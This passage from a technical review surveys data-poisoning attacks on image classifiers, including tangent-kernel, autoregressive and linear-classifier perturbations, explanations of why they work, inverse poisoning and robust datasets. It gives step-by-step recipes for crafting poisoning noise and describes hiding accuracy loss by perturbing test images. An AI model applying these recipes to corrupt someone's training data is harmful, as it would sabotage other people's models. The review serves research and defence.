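$$-\alpha\,\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big)\,K(x,x_j), \qquad K(x,x_j)=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_j).$$

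K is the neural tangent kernel. It gives the effect of training on one image on the network's answer for another. In the limit of infinite width, K no longer depends on the random start and stays constant during training, so the result of the whole run has a closed form. For training images D with labels $Y_D$, the average prediction on validation images V after training time t is

$$\bar f(V)=K_{VD}\,K_{DD}^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta t K_{DD}}\big)\,Y_D,$$

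where η is the learning rate, and $K_{VD}$ and $K_{DD}$ hold the kernel values for all pairs of images. The perturbations enter only through these two matrices. The poisoner can therefore differentiate the validation loss with respect to every training pixel and climb it with projected gradient steps.

For all of CIFAR-10, $K_{DD}$ would have 2.5 billion entries, so Yuan and Wu work on groups of a few thousand images. According to Hapuarachchi and Xiong, an earlier study needed 5.2 hours to compute the perturbations. Yuan and Wu report that their attack also lowered accuracy from 99% to 15% on MNIST, but only from 99% to 72% on two ImageNet classes. It was more effective than DeepConfuse when the poisoner didn't know the victim's architecture, but less effective when the poisoner did.

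### Noise made without a model

In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) fill an image-sized grid with numbers, each a weighted sum of its neighbours, using a different set of weights for each class. This requires neither a network nor the dataset.

In a one-dimensional example with two weights, each number is the average of the two before it. A sequence that starts with 8 and 0 continues 4, 2, 3, 2.5, and one that starts with −4 and 4 continues 0, 2, 1, 1.5. A filter that adds half of one number to half of the next and subtracts the third gives zero everywhere on both sequences, even though they look unrelated. A convolutional network consists largely of such filters, so it can easily learn to recognize the rule.

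For real images, the method works as follows.

1. Draw eight random weights for each colour channel of each class, and scale them to sum to one. Reject any set whose filter responds too weakly to noise made with earlier sets, because the classes would be hard to tell apart.
2. For each image, fill the first two rows and columns of the grid with random numbers.
3. Slide a 3 by 3 window across the grid, computing the last value in the window from the other eight.
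4. Discard the random rows and columns, scale the result to the L2 budget, and add it to the image.

The budget is an L2 norm of 1 for CIFAR images and 3 for the larger STL-10 images, so the average change allowed per value is the same. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used the same ten sets of weights on three datasets. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 93.62% to 11.75% on CIFAR-10, from 83.65% to 11.65% on STL-10 and from 96.40% to 6.77% on SVHN. At half the budget, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 14.28%, while error-minimizing perturbations of the same size reduced it to 48.07%.

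This attack has the same aim as adversarial poisoning and a similar limit on its changes, but it isn't strictly adversarial poisoning because it doesn't use the methods for making adversarial examples. That makes it useful for testing explanations of why the other attacks work.

### A linear classifier as the crafting model

Perturbation-Induced Linearization, from Liu and colleagues, replaces the deep crafting network with a linear classifier trained on the clean pixels. With f for that classifier, it chooses each δ to minimize

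$$\lambda\,L\big(f(\delta),y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x-\delta),\,\text{uniform}\big),$$

and releases the image x − δ. The first term makes δ alone look like the true class to the linear classifier. The second makes the released image look equally like every class, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measuring how far the prediction is from uniform. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.9.

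The first term doesn't contain the image, so it pulls all the perturbations for a class toward the same pattern. The method subtracts that pattern, which lowers the linear classifier's score for the true class, as an error-maximizing attack on a linear model would. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 92.11% to 12.77% on CIFAR-10, from 72.70% to 2.11% on CIFAR-100 and from 66.00% to 2.26% on 100 ImageNet classes.

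### Costs and a common comparison

The two 2026 comparisons that ranked Fowl and colleagues' method also cover most of these methods. In the table, the times and the ResNet-18 accuracies come from Liu and colleagues, and the ResNet-50 accuracies come from Hapuarachchi and Xiong. Synthetic noise is a method from Yu and colleagues, described below.

| Method | What the poisoner needs | Time | ResNet-18 from scratch | Pretrained ResNet-50 |
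|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConfuse | Training data, hundreds of victim runs | Not timed | Not tested | 40.21% |
| Error-minimizing | Whole training set, a network trained alongside | 28 minutes | 24.82% | 30.76% |
| Tangent kernel | Training and validation data | Not timed | 30.22% | 55.32% |
| Error-maximizing | Training data, a trained network | 11 hours | 19.11% | 76.56% |
| Linear classifier | Training data | 41 seconds | 12.87% | Not tested |
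| Autoregressive | Labels and image size | 4.2 hours | 17.57% | 57.95% |
| Synthetic noise | Labels and image size | 2.5 seconds | 23.92% | 47.30% |

The long time for autoregressive noise is surprising, since Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe the method as fast and needing no graphics card. It may be slow in an ordinary program because it computes the values in a grid one after another. The accuracies aren't exactly comparable either, because autoregressive and synthetic noise have an L2 budget, while most of the others have an L∞ budget.

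Of the five methods included in both tests, autoregressive noise and error-maximizing perturbations did the most damage to the network trained from scratch and the least to the pretrained one. If this result holds for other networks, a data owner who expects scrapers to fine-tune existing models would do better with error-minimizing perturbations.

### Why raising and lowering the loss both work

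Error-maximizing perturbations raise the crafting model's loss on an image, and error-minimizing ones lower it. Neither improves the victim's later performance, which doesn't depend on that loss. The victim trains only on the images and their labels, and both methods give images with the same label similar perturbations.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, tested how similar these perturbations are. They trained a linear classifier to predict each image's label from its perturbation alone. It predicted 100% of the labels correctly for DeepConfuse, the tangent-kernel attack, error-minimizing perturbations and class-targeted error-maximizing perturbations, and 91.5% for untargeted error-maximizing perturbations. The same kind of classifier, trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, correctly labeled only 49.9% of those same images.

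Yu and colleagues conclude that the perturbations are shortcuts, patterns that predict the label in the training set but are absent from clean data. Learning such a pattern brings the training loss close to zero, which stops the model from learning more, as with Tao and colleagues' shared class patterns. On this account, the sign of the loss affects only which pattern each class receives.

To test whether easy patterns alone would be enough, they made synthetic noise. They drew random points around the corners of a high-dimensional cube, with each class at its own corner, and turned the points into faint patterns of coloured patches. Making the noise for ImageNet took seconds, compared with dozens of hours for earlier attacks, and the noise was about as damaging.

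Other tests confirm that victim models learn the perturbations. When Feng and colleagues gave their CIFAR-10 victim only the generator's noise for an image, it predicted that image's label 78.57% of the time for training images and 72.98% for test images. Liu and colleagues moved perturbations onto randomly chosen clean test images. A network trained on data perturbed by their own method predicted the perturbation's label rather than the image's 96.36% of the time. The rate was 99.52% for autoregressive noise and 88.49% for the tangent-kernel attack.

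One attack, a variant of error-minimizing noise crafted with an adversarially trained network, failed this test. Its victim's predictions matched the moved perturbations only 17.97% of the time. That victim was no better at classifying clean images, so it had apparently learned something that depended on the combination of perturbation and image.

### Patterns that a linear classifier cannot find

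*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) repeated the linear test with newer attacks and found that autoregressive perturbations are an exception. A linear classifier could fit only 39.58% of them, although they are among the most damaging. Perturbations therefore don't have to be linearly separable to ruin a network.

This happens because reversing the signs of all the random starting numbers reverses the signs of the whole perturbation, so each pattern is as likely as its negative. The average perturbation is therefore zero for every class, and a classifier that adds up weighted pixels has no difference between classes to use. A convolutional network can still tell the classes apart by applying the right filter and checking whether the response is zero, which doesn't depend on the signs. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the weights of a three-layer convolutional network by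 hand so that it classified the noise perfectly.

Linear separability isn't sufficient either. When every image of a class gets the same random noise, a linear classifier can easily separate the noise, since there are only ten patterns. But when Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with such noise at an L2 norm of 0.5, it still reached 93.76% accuracy. At a norm of 1, its accuracy fell to 18.45%, while a VGG-19 still reached 81.98%. Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise therefore shows only that some separable patterns are enough.

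The shortcut account still holds if "easy" means easy for the particular victim. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* has figures that can be used to check this. In the table, the values for the linear fits are training accuracies, and the last three columns are accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 images.

| Training data | Linear fit, perturbations alone | Linear fit, perturbed images | Two-layer network | LeNet-5 | ResNet-18 |
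|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 47.99% | 56.15% | 80.68% | 94.45% |
| Error-minimizing | 99.32% | 99.37% | 32.50% | 26.30% | 24.17% |
| Tangent kernel | 99.94% | 95.02% | 39.34% | 44.06% | 23.11% |
| Error-maximizing | 86.53% | 56.96% | 55.78% | 31.38% | 11.21% |
| Autoregressive | 42.09% | 48.13% | 56.75% | 73.33% | 17.41% |

Autoregressive noise doesn't harm the two-layer network, which has no convolutions. It slightly harms LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, and severely harms ResNet-18. Error-maximizing perturbations don't harm the two-layer network either. A linear classifier can separate most of these perturbations on their own, but not after they are added to the pictures. Error-minimizing and tangent-kernel perturbations remain separable in the pictures, and they harm all three networks.

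This may also explain the odd ranking on the pretrained ResNet-50. Hapuarachchi and Xiong fitted linear classifiers to the perturbed images and reached at least 98.99% accuracy for DeepConfuse, error-minimizing, tangent-kernel and synthetic perturbations, but only 76.12% for error-maximizing perturbations and 48.75% for autoregressive noise. The last two were also the weakest against the pretrained network. That network was fine-tuned for only 30 epochs at a low learning rate, so it may have learned only the simplest patterns. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) proposes using the same gap in linear fit to detect perturbations in a dataset.

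Linear classifiers lose little accuracy when trained on poisoned data. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* reports that a linear classifier scored 39.13% on clean images after clean training and 32.09% after training on error-minimizing perturbations, and counts this as evidence against the linear-shortcut account. But a linear classifier has little accuracy to lose on CIFAR-10, and it doesn't build features layer by layer as a deep network does. The damage seems to require both an easy pattern and a model that would otherwise have learned much more.

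Liu and colleagues propose instead that the perturbations make deep networks behave more like linear ones. They estimated linearity by measuring how much accuracy a single-step adversarial attack removes. With half of the training data perturbed, all eight methods made networks more vulnerable, by 9.60 to 25.44 percentage points for an attack of 1/255. Autoregressive noise increased vulnerability by 25.15 points even though its pattern isn't linear in the pixels, so the measure probably reflects sensitivity to small changes, which a strongly nonlinear network can also have.

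### The mutual-information account

*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* argues that effective perturbations, whatever the attack, always reduce the mutual information between the features that a network computes from a clean image and those it computes from the perturbed version. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another, and is zero if they are independent. According to the paper, this reduction is why what the network learns about perturbed images no longer applies to clean ones.

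Mutual information is hard to estimate for long lists of features, so the experiments project the features onto 2,000 random directions, estimate the information along each with a histogram, and average the results. For a ResNet-18, the estimate was 0.712 with clean data, 0.675 with random noise, 0.640 with error-minimizing perturbations and 0.562 with autoregressive noise.

Across ten kinds of perturbation, the fall in mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the fall in accuracy. For linear separability, the correlation was only 0.03 when measured on the perturbations and 0.28 when measured on the perturbed images. The comparison slightly favours mutual information, because only the 0.78 figure includes random noise, which barely lowers either mutual information or accuracy. Recalculating that figure for the nine attacks used for linear separability gives 0.70. Also leaving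 out the attack that the authors designed to reduce mutual information gives 0.57, from only eight attacks.

That attack provides more direct evidence. It makes the features of images in the same class as similar as possible, which by the paper's theory reduces mutual information. It lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy to 9.95% and even the two-layer network's to 17.82%. Adding a penalty on mutual information to the error-minimizing attack lowered the victim's accuracy from 24.17% to 15.62%. But pulling each class's features together also creates a pattern that is very easy to learn, and a linear classifier could fit 99.89% of the new attack's perturbations, so we would expect the same success under the shortcut account.

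One of the paper's own results is hard to reconcile with its explanation. With error-minimizing perturbations, mutual information fell by 0.072 under ordinary training and by 0.073 under adversarial training. Accuracy fell by 70 points in the first case and by half a point in the second, so a drop in mutual information of that size evidently doesn't determine how much accuracy is lost.

The theoretical support is also loose. Writing R for the error, I for the mutual information, H(Y) for the entropy of the labels and d for a distance between the two sets of features, the paper proves under Gaussian assumptions that

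$$R_{\text{clean}} \le R_{\text{perturbed}} - 4I + 4H(Y) + \tfrac12 d.$$

Low mutual information raises this upper bound on the error without necessarily raising the error itself. With ten equally common classes, 4H(Y) is about 9.2, and four times the estimates above is less than 3. With these values the bound would allow any error rate, though the estimates come from one-dimensional projections and may be too low. Mutual information is better understood as a measure of how differently a network treats clean and perturbed images than as the cause of that difference.

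### Shortcuts or non-robust features

The non-robust features in Fowl and colleagues' explanation also occur in natural images, but shortcuts need not. In both explanations the victim model learns the perturbations, but the explanations differ about its behavior on clean images.

If a victim has learned natural features under the wrong labels, it should confuse particular pairs of classes and score below chance. If it has learned an artificial pattern, its accuracy should fall toward chance on clean images, because they don't contain the pattern. Class-targeted error-maximizing perturbations fit the first prediction, as the confusions and the relabelling experiments showed. DeepConfuse also fits it on MNIST, where the victim could only reach an accuracy as low as 0.25% by learning to recognize digits and label them wrongly. Feng and colleagues also plotted the weights of a linear SVM trained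 on their perturbed digits, which pointed the opposite way from the usual digit templates. Autoregressive noise fits the second prediction, with accuracies near chance (10%) on CIFAR-10 and STL-10.

Error-minimizing perturbations are the best test of the non-robust-feature and shortcut accounts, which disagree about whether these perturbations should do harm. If the perturbations only strengthened natural features of the correct class, the victim model would learn correct, if fragile, features and should still do fairly well on clean images. Tao and colleagues' own-class perturbations come close to this, leaving 61.35% accuracy, but Huang and colleagues' perturbations leave only about 20%. Huang and colleagues' crafting network trains on the perturbed images from the start, so the network and the perturbations can converge on patterns that natural images lack. Shortcuts can explain the lower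 accuracy, which non-robust features alone can't.

The attacks also differ in how much they rely on the weakness behind adversarial examples. Error-maximizing perturbations rely on it most, because they must transfer from a cleanly trained network to the victim. Error-minimizing perturbations, DeepConfuse and the tangent-kernel attack use pixel gradients, but they don't need a network that has already learned natural non-robust features. Liu and colleagues' linear classifier has no deep layers to exploit, and the attack relies on many small pixel changes adding up. Autoregressive noise, synthetic noise and the one-pixel attack don't use gradients.

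All of these methods still need a victim model that can become sensitive to small changes during training. If changes within the budget could not alter a network's prediction, the network could not use them to predict the label, whether the pattern came from another class or was random.

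## Inverse poisoning: changes that raise accuracy

### The return favor algorithm with a good target

Chan-Hon-Tong also ran the return favor algorithm toward weights that classify well. He again took the target weights from an SVM trained on the test images, but this time he kept their sign. As before, he changed every training image and scored the retrained SVM on the same test images.

| Dataset | Clean training data | One pass (±1 per value) | Three passes (up to ±3) |
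|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 82% | 92% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53% | 66% | 78% |

After three passes, the SVM made about a third as many errors on CIFAR-10 as it had with clean data, and fewer than half as many on CIFAR-100.

Chan-Hon-Tong writes that these results beat the best honest ones of the time, and that the gain equalled three years of research on CIFAR. The first claim is wrong for CIFAR-10. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020) trained networks on clean data and got 94.4% with a ResNet-18 and 95.41% with a WideResNet-28-10, both designs from 2016 or earlier. Their ResNet-18 reached 76.64% on CIFAR-100, slightly less than his 78%. But ResNet-18 was a small network by the standards of 2018, so 78% is unlikely to have been a record on CIFAR-100 either. His improvement over his own baseline is large mainly because that baseline,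 a linear classifier on borrowed VGG features, has such low accuracy.

The comparison is also unfair to the other networks, which never had access to the test labels. Chan-Hon-Tong says the gain is unsurprising because his target weights contain knowledge of the test set. His control experiment, which used target weights from the training images, produced no gain. If he moved each image toward its own class in that experiment, as one reading of his description suggests, then inverse poisoning failed a fair test.

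### How much a small change can carry

The two-class mixture with 40,000 weak features shows how information about the test data gets into the training data. With unlimited training data, the averaging learner finds the class mean μ and classifies 98.7% of new samples correctly.

Now give it only 1,000 samples. The estimate for each feature has a typical error of 1/√1000, or about 0.03, which is three times a weak feature's mean of 0.01. Over all the features, these errors form a vector e of length

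$$\|e\| \approx \sqrt{40{,}001/1000} \approx 6.3,$$

while μ itself has a length of only 2.24. The learned weights are w = μ + e. Their product with μ is still about 5, but their squared length has grown from 5 to about 45, so accuracy falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{5}{\sqrt{45}}\right) \approx 77\%.$$

A helper who knows the true mean μ can compute e and subtract $y_i e$ from every training sample. This moves the average back to exactly μ and restores the accuracy to 98.7%. Nobody would notice the change, because the typical feature moves by 0.03 against noise of 1, and each sample, which lies about 200 from the centre of its class, moves by 6.3. But the helper needs μ to compute e, and μ is what the learner was trying to estimate.

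A more realistic helper has 1,000 extra labelled samples, whose average is v. If he shifts each training sample by $y_i(v-w)/2$, the learner ends up with the weights (w + v)/2. It would have learned the same weights from all 2,000 samples together, and they classify 84.1% of new samples correctly.

If the helper's extra samples are the test set, each test sample's own noise is part of v. This adds 40,000/2,000 = 20 to a score that would otherwise average 5, with a standard deviation of 5. The learner then gets fewer than one in a million of these test samples wrong, so its measured accuracy is above 98.7%, the highest any classifier can reach on new samples from this mixture. Its actual accuracy on new samples is still 84.1%.

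### What a fair test needs

As with the attack, a tester must not use the scoring images to choose the changes. This requires three separate sets of labelled images: one for training, one for choosing the changes and one for the final score.

1. Use the second set for every choice: the target weights, the number of passes, the size of the budget and the point at which to stop.
2. Perturb the training set, train a new model on it, and score that model once on the third set.
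3. Train the same kind of model on the first two sets together, without perturbations, and score it on the third set too.

Without the last step, the perturbations would seem to cause a gain that comes from having more labelled data. In the example with 1,000 extra samples, training on the perturbed set gives accuracy 7 points higher than training on the original set, but the same accuracy as training on the original set and the extra samples combined.

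The images in the third set must also be unaltered, because it is even easier to make a trained model look good by changing its test images. In a 2020 paper, Tao and colleagues took images that a model got wrong and used projected gradient descent, with a budget of 8/255, to lower the loss on the true label. They call the results "hypocritical examples".

| Model | Clean CIFAR-10 test images | Perturbed test images |
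|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained normally | 94.4% | 100% |
| ResNet-18, trained on random labels | 9.8% | 100% |
| WideResNet-28-10, trained on poisoned images | 10.42% | 100% |
| Fully connected network, untrained | 8.56% | 99.56% |

None of these models improved, since their weights did not change. The third row matters most to someone checking for poisoning. An attacker who lowers a model's accuracy can hide the drop by also perturbing the images used to measure it, which weakens the common argument that the victim will notice the drop before using the model.

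Making inputs easier to classify also has honest uses. In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) optimized objects so that existing vision models would detect or classify them with confidence. The method is meant for people who can influence the design of the objects a vision system has to recognize, and the researchers tested it on standard benchmarks, in simulated robotics and in the real world. It improves recognition of the redesigned objects, whereas inverse poisoning is supposed to improve a model's accuracy on unmodified inputs.

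### Help that needs no test labels

A helper can also contribute knowledge other than labels. Suppose he knows only that all 40,000 weak features in the mixture have the same mean. He can estimate that mean from 40 million numbers in the 1,000 training samples, with an error of about 0.00016. If he shifts the samples so that every weak feature averages this value, accuracy returns to about 98.7% without any extra samples. The training data already contained this information, but the averaging learner couldn't use it because it treated each feature separately.

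Training a deep network is a search for good weights, and it can end at poor ones. Changes to the data might also raise accuracy by making this search easier, even if they add no knowledge about the classes. *Friendly Training* (Marullo, Tiezzi and colleagues, 2021) tried this by temporarily simplifying the images that are hard for the network. Each training step works as follows.

1. Take a small batch of training images, with all perturbations set to zero.
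2. Run several steps of gradient descent on the pixels to lower the current network's loss on the true labels, leaving out images that it already classifies with high confidence.
3. Update the network's weights using the altered images.
4. Discard the perturbations, and use fewer pixel steps as training goes on. After a set point, train only on the original images.

The second step is close to what Huang and colleagues do to make data useless for training. But their perturbations stay in the dataset, so the network can rely on them throughout training. Friendly training computes a new perturbation each time and ends with unaltered data. In a sample run on handwritten digits, the network's test error was higher than under ordinary training while the images were altered, and fell below it only after the alterations stopped.

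In a second paper, Marullo, Tiezzi and colleagues (2021), in *Being Friends Instead of Adversaries*, replaced the separate calculation for each image with an auxiliary network that learns how to simplify images. It trains alongside the classifier to minimize

$$L\big(f(s(x)),y\big)+\eta\,\|s(x)-x\|^2,$$

where s(x) is the simplified image and η is a penalty that grows during training, forcing the changes to shrink. The auxiliary network is dropped before the end. The table shows test error, so lower is better, averaged over three runs.

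| Task and network | Ordinary training | Friendly training | With auxiliary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits on photographs, two convolutional layers | 7.25% | 6.80% | 6.59% |
| Digits on photographs, four convolutional layers | 5.15% | 5.03% | 4.96% |
| Digits on photographs, deep fully connected | 21.06% | 21.74% | 20.91% |
| CIFAR-10, four convolutional layers | 29.75% | 30.19% | 29.00% |
| CIFAR-10 with 10% of labels shuffled, ResNet-18 | 9.30% | 8.92% | 8.10% |
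| Film reviews, deep fully connected | 13.27% | 13.66% | 11.93% |

Some of the gains are real, but most are small. Friendly training without the auxiliary network made three of these six results worse. Marullo and colleagues found that fully connected networks usually didn't benefit, which they attributed to noisy perturbations spread over nearly all the pixels. With convolutional networks, the changes concentrated on the digits. The friendly methods also had several extra settings, and the experimenters tried many combinations of them on validation data. This gave the friendly methods more chances than ordinary training to produce a good result.

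The clearest benefit came with wrong labels. A carefully tuned ResNet-18 gained only marginally on clean CIFAR-10, so Marullo and colleagues shuffled some of the labels. The auxiliary network's advantage grew with the share of labels shuffled, reaching about 8 percentage points at high noise levels. They think simplifying the data helps the network discard noisy information. Training with the auxiliary network took about 1.5 times as long.

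Friendly training computes perturbations in a similar way to inverse poisoning, but it can't produce an improved dataset for someone else to use. The perturbations depend on the network's current weights, and whoever trains the model has to recompute them and then remove them.

### Rewriting a dataset to make models robust

Other researchers have produced fixed datasets meant to raise the robust accuracy of any model trained on them. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker perturbs them within a stated limit.

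Ilyas and colleagues built one such dataset to test their theory of non-robust features. If fragile patterns make networks vulnerable, then removing those patterns from the training images should give a robust network even with ordinary training. They couldn't edit the features directly, so they used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to decide which ones to keep. Let g(x) be the list of features that this network computes just before its final layer. For each training image x, they started from a different, randomly chosen training image and changed its pixels to solve

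$$\min_{x_r}\;\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2.$$

After 1,000 steps, the new image $x_r$ had nearly the same robust features as x and received x's label. Any other features came from the unrelated starting image, so on average they did not help predict the label. Another version started from random noise and took 10,000 steps.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attacked, L2 budget 0.25 | Attacked, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
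| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset started from images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset started from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Training on the new dataset lowered the network's clean accuracy by about 10 points, so it isn't inverse poisoning in the strict sense. The changes aren't small either, since each image began as a picture of something else. The improvement came from what the adversarially trained network had already learned about which features survive an attack.

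As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a normally trained network supplying the features. A model trained on the resulting images reached 87.68% clean accuracy but only 0.82% under the weaker attack, so robustness depended on the choice of features. They also ran attacks of up to 2,500 steps against the model trained on the robust dataset, and its accuracy levelled off at 48.27%.

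Later tests with stronger attacks gave much less favourable results. In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) rebuilt the dataset using a network adversarially trained under L∞. They trained models on it and attacked them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, some of which don't use gradients. They did the same with a dataset of their own.

Their method, adv-KIP, uses the formula for very wide networks that Yuan and Wu used for poisoning, but with the opposite aim. Let S be the images to be rewritten, $Y_S$ their labels, and T another batch of training images, with labels $Y_T$, that stands in for test data. The method solves

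$$\min_{S,\,Y_S}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;L\big(K_{T+\delta,\,S}\,K_{SS}^{-1}\,Y_S,\;Y_T\big),$$

where the product of kernel matrices gives the predictions of a model fitted to S. It repeatedly attacks the images in T, then adjusts the pixels and labels in S so that a model fitted to them would resist that attack. The official test set plays no part. Nothing limits the size of the changes, though Tsilivis and colleagues say that the rewritten images look similar to the originals.

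The method seemed to work on the kernel models themselves. On MNIST with an attack budget of 0.3, robust accuracy against PGD rose from 0.07% to 42.94%, while clean accuracy fell only from 98.46% to 97.67%. The next table shows the results for real networks trained on CIFAR-10 versions of both datasets and attacked with a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
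|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Ordinary, robust dataset | 59.15% | 52.91% | 0.00% |
| Small convolutional | Ordinary, adv-KIP dataset | 72.10% | 67.03% | 0.00% |
| Small convolutional | Adversarial, original images | 58.07% | 31.49% | 26.18% |
| ResNet-20 | Ordinary, robust dataset | 66.29% | 7.35% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-20 | Ordinary, adv-KIP dataset | 81.53% | 0.20% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-20 | Adversarial, original images | 73.95% | 39.17% | 35.35% |

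The small network trained on the adv-KIP dataset has zero accuracy under AutoAttack, although it looks more than twice as robust as the adversarially trained network when tested with PGD alone.

The models had become extremely confident about nearly every test image. When a network is that sure of a correct answer, its loss is almost zero and so is the gradient with respect to the pixels, so PGD has no direction to follow. An image just as close to the original may still fool the network, but a gradient attack doesn't find it. Researchers already knew this problem, called obfuscated gradients, from defences that alter the model. Tsilivis and colleagues showed that training data alone can cause it. The loss on correctly classified images vanished while the loss on misclassified ones kept growing, whereas adversarial training lowered both losses.

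The original robust dataset used an L2 budget, and Tsilivis and colleagues report similar findings for that version. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports a less negative result from a 2026 retest. Ordinary training on a robust dataset gave 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. That is above the near-zero figure for ordinary training on ordinary images, but far too low to serve as a defence. Anyone who claims that a rewritten dataset makes models robust should therefore show results against attacks that don't depend on gradients.

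### Accuracy gained at the expense of robustness

The opposite trade-off, in which a model gains clean accuracy but becomes easier to attack, is easier to produce. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) did this with small perturbations in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*. Their victim model uses adversarial training, which normally lowers clean accuracy somewhat because it trains the network not to rely on useful but fragile features. The perturbations strengthen those features until the network starts to use them again.

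For the best linear classifier on the mixture, adversarial training with an L∞ budget of ε amounts to subtracting ε from each feature's mean and ignoring any feature whose mean was smaller than ε. With ε = 0.02, the weak features, whose means are 0.01, drop out and only the strong one remains. Shifting every feature by 0.02 toward the label before training raises the means to 1.02 and 0.03. Adversarial training then subtracts 0.02 from each, leaving 1 and 0.01, so the classifier learns the same weights as it would from ordinary training on clean data.

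| Adversarial training on | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Original samples | 84.1% | 83.6% |
| Samples shifted toward the label | 98.7% | 8.8% |

Tao and colleagues tested this on real images with a budget of 8/255 for both changing the training data and adversarial training. For their crafting model, they adversarially trained a ResNet-18 for 10 epochs with a smaller budget of 2/255. They perturbed each training image to lower this model's loss on the true label. Because the crafting model was slightly robust, its perturbations were more effective than those from a normally trained model. The victim was a new ResNet-18.

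| Dataset | Clean accuracy, original data | Clean accuracy, perturbed data | AutoAttack, original data | AutoAttack, perturbed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.17% | 88.07% | 46.99% | 35.44% |
| SVHN | 93.95% | 96.06% | 50.50% | 35.43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.15% | 62.22% | 24.30% | 18.74% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.34% | 55.92% | 18.54% | 12.53% |

These perturbations are small, fixed before training, and computed without the test set, and they raise accuracy on clean images on all four datasets. That makes them a better example of inverse poisoning than Chan-Hon-Tong's experiment, even though Tao and colleagues designed them as an attack. They also raised clean-image accuracy for five other architectures on CIFAR-10, including a VGG-16 that went from 77.15% to 87.20%.

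But the perturbations only recover accuracy lost to adversarial training. Ordinary training gave 94.23% on the original CIFAR-10 images, well above 88.07%, and 75.92% on the perturbed ones. The perturbed dataset therefore helps a victim that uses adversarial training but harms one that uses ordinary training, so a claim that perturbations raise accuracy means little without the training method.

A victim can recover the lost robustness by training with a larger budget. Tao and colleagues prove that twice the attacker's budget ε is always enough, since every image within ε of the original lies within 2ε of the perturbed version. On CIFAR-10, a training budget of 14/255 raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 48.63%, but clean accuracy fell to 80.00%, which erased the apparent improvement.

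He, Tian and colleagues, in *Deferred Poisoning*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, aim to leave clean accuracy unchanged while making an ordinarily trained model fragile. Their procedure alternates between training a network on both the clean and the perturbed images and updating the perturbations to minimize

$$L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)-\mathrm{tr}(H^\top H).$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, and the trace term adds up their squares. The first term keeps the images easy to classify. The second makes the loss curve sharply around each image, so the loss can rise quickly when the image changes a little. Computing H took about 8 seconds for CIFAR-10 images, so He and colleagues instead compute its product with a single vector, which takes about 0.008 seconds and gives a lower bound on the size of H.

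On TinyImageNet, a ResNet-18 scored 72% on clean images whether it was trained on the original or the perturbed data. He and colleagues measured fragility by dividing the smallest change that fooled the model by the size of the image. Training on the perturbed data lowered the average ratio from 0.28% to 0.09% under DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest such change. Under PGD, the ratio fell only from 0.50% to 0.42%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the attack.

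The attack was much easier to notice on the other two datasets. It lowered a VGG-16's accuracy from 89% to 75% on clean CIFAR-10 images and from 95% to 88% on SVHN, although He and colleagues describe the accuracies of clean and poisoned models as almost the same. Anyone who knew what accuracy to expect on CIFAR-10 would notice a loss of 14 points. Adding Gaussian noise to the test images lowered the poisoned model's accuracy by another 30 points, compared with 9 for the clean model, so a tester could detect the damage without running an adversarial attack.

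## Measuring the effect: share of data changed, model trained and worst case

### The untouched images as a baseline

A poisoner who perturbs half of a training set also leaves the victim with half as many clean images. Some of the lost accuracy comes from this reduction and would have occurred even if the poisoner had deleted those images instead of perturbing them. To isolate the effect of the perturbations, a tester has to compare a model trained on the whole set with one trained on only the untouched images.

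Fowl and colleagues made this comparison with their error-maximizing perturbations at a budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

| Share of images left clean | CIFAR-10, clean part only | CIFAR-10, whole mixture | ImageNet, clean part only | ImageNet, whole mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
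| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

Adding the perturbed images to the clean tenth of CIFAR-10 raised accuracy by 3 points, from 82.30% to the 85.34% in the first row. A ResNet-18 trained on all the clean images reached 94.56%, which is 9 points higher, but that gap doesn't measure harm from adding the perturbed images. When half of the images were clean, adding the perturbed half lowered accuracy by 0.28 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.59 on ImageNet. Fowl and colleagues conclude that the perturbed images don't significantly improve on the clean ones alone. That is fair when at least 20% of the data is clean, but the 3-point gain in the first row is far larger than their stated uncertainty of about 0.1 points.

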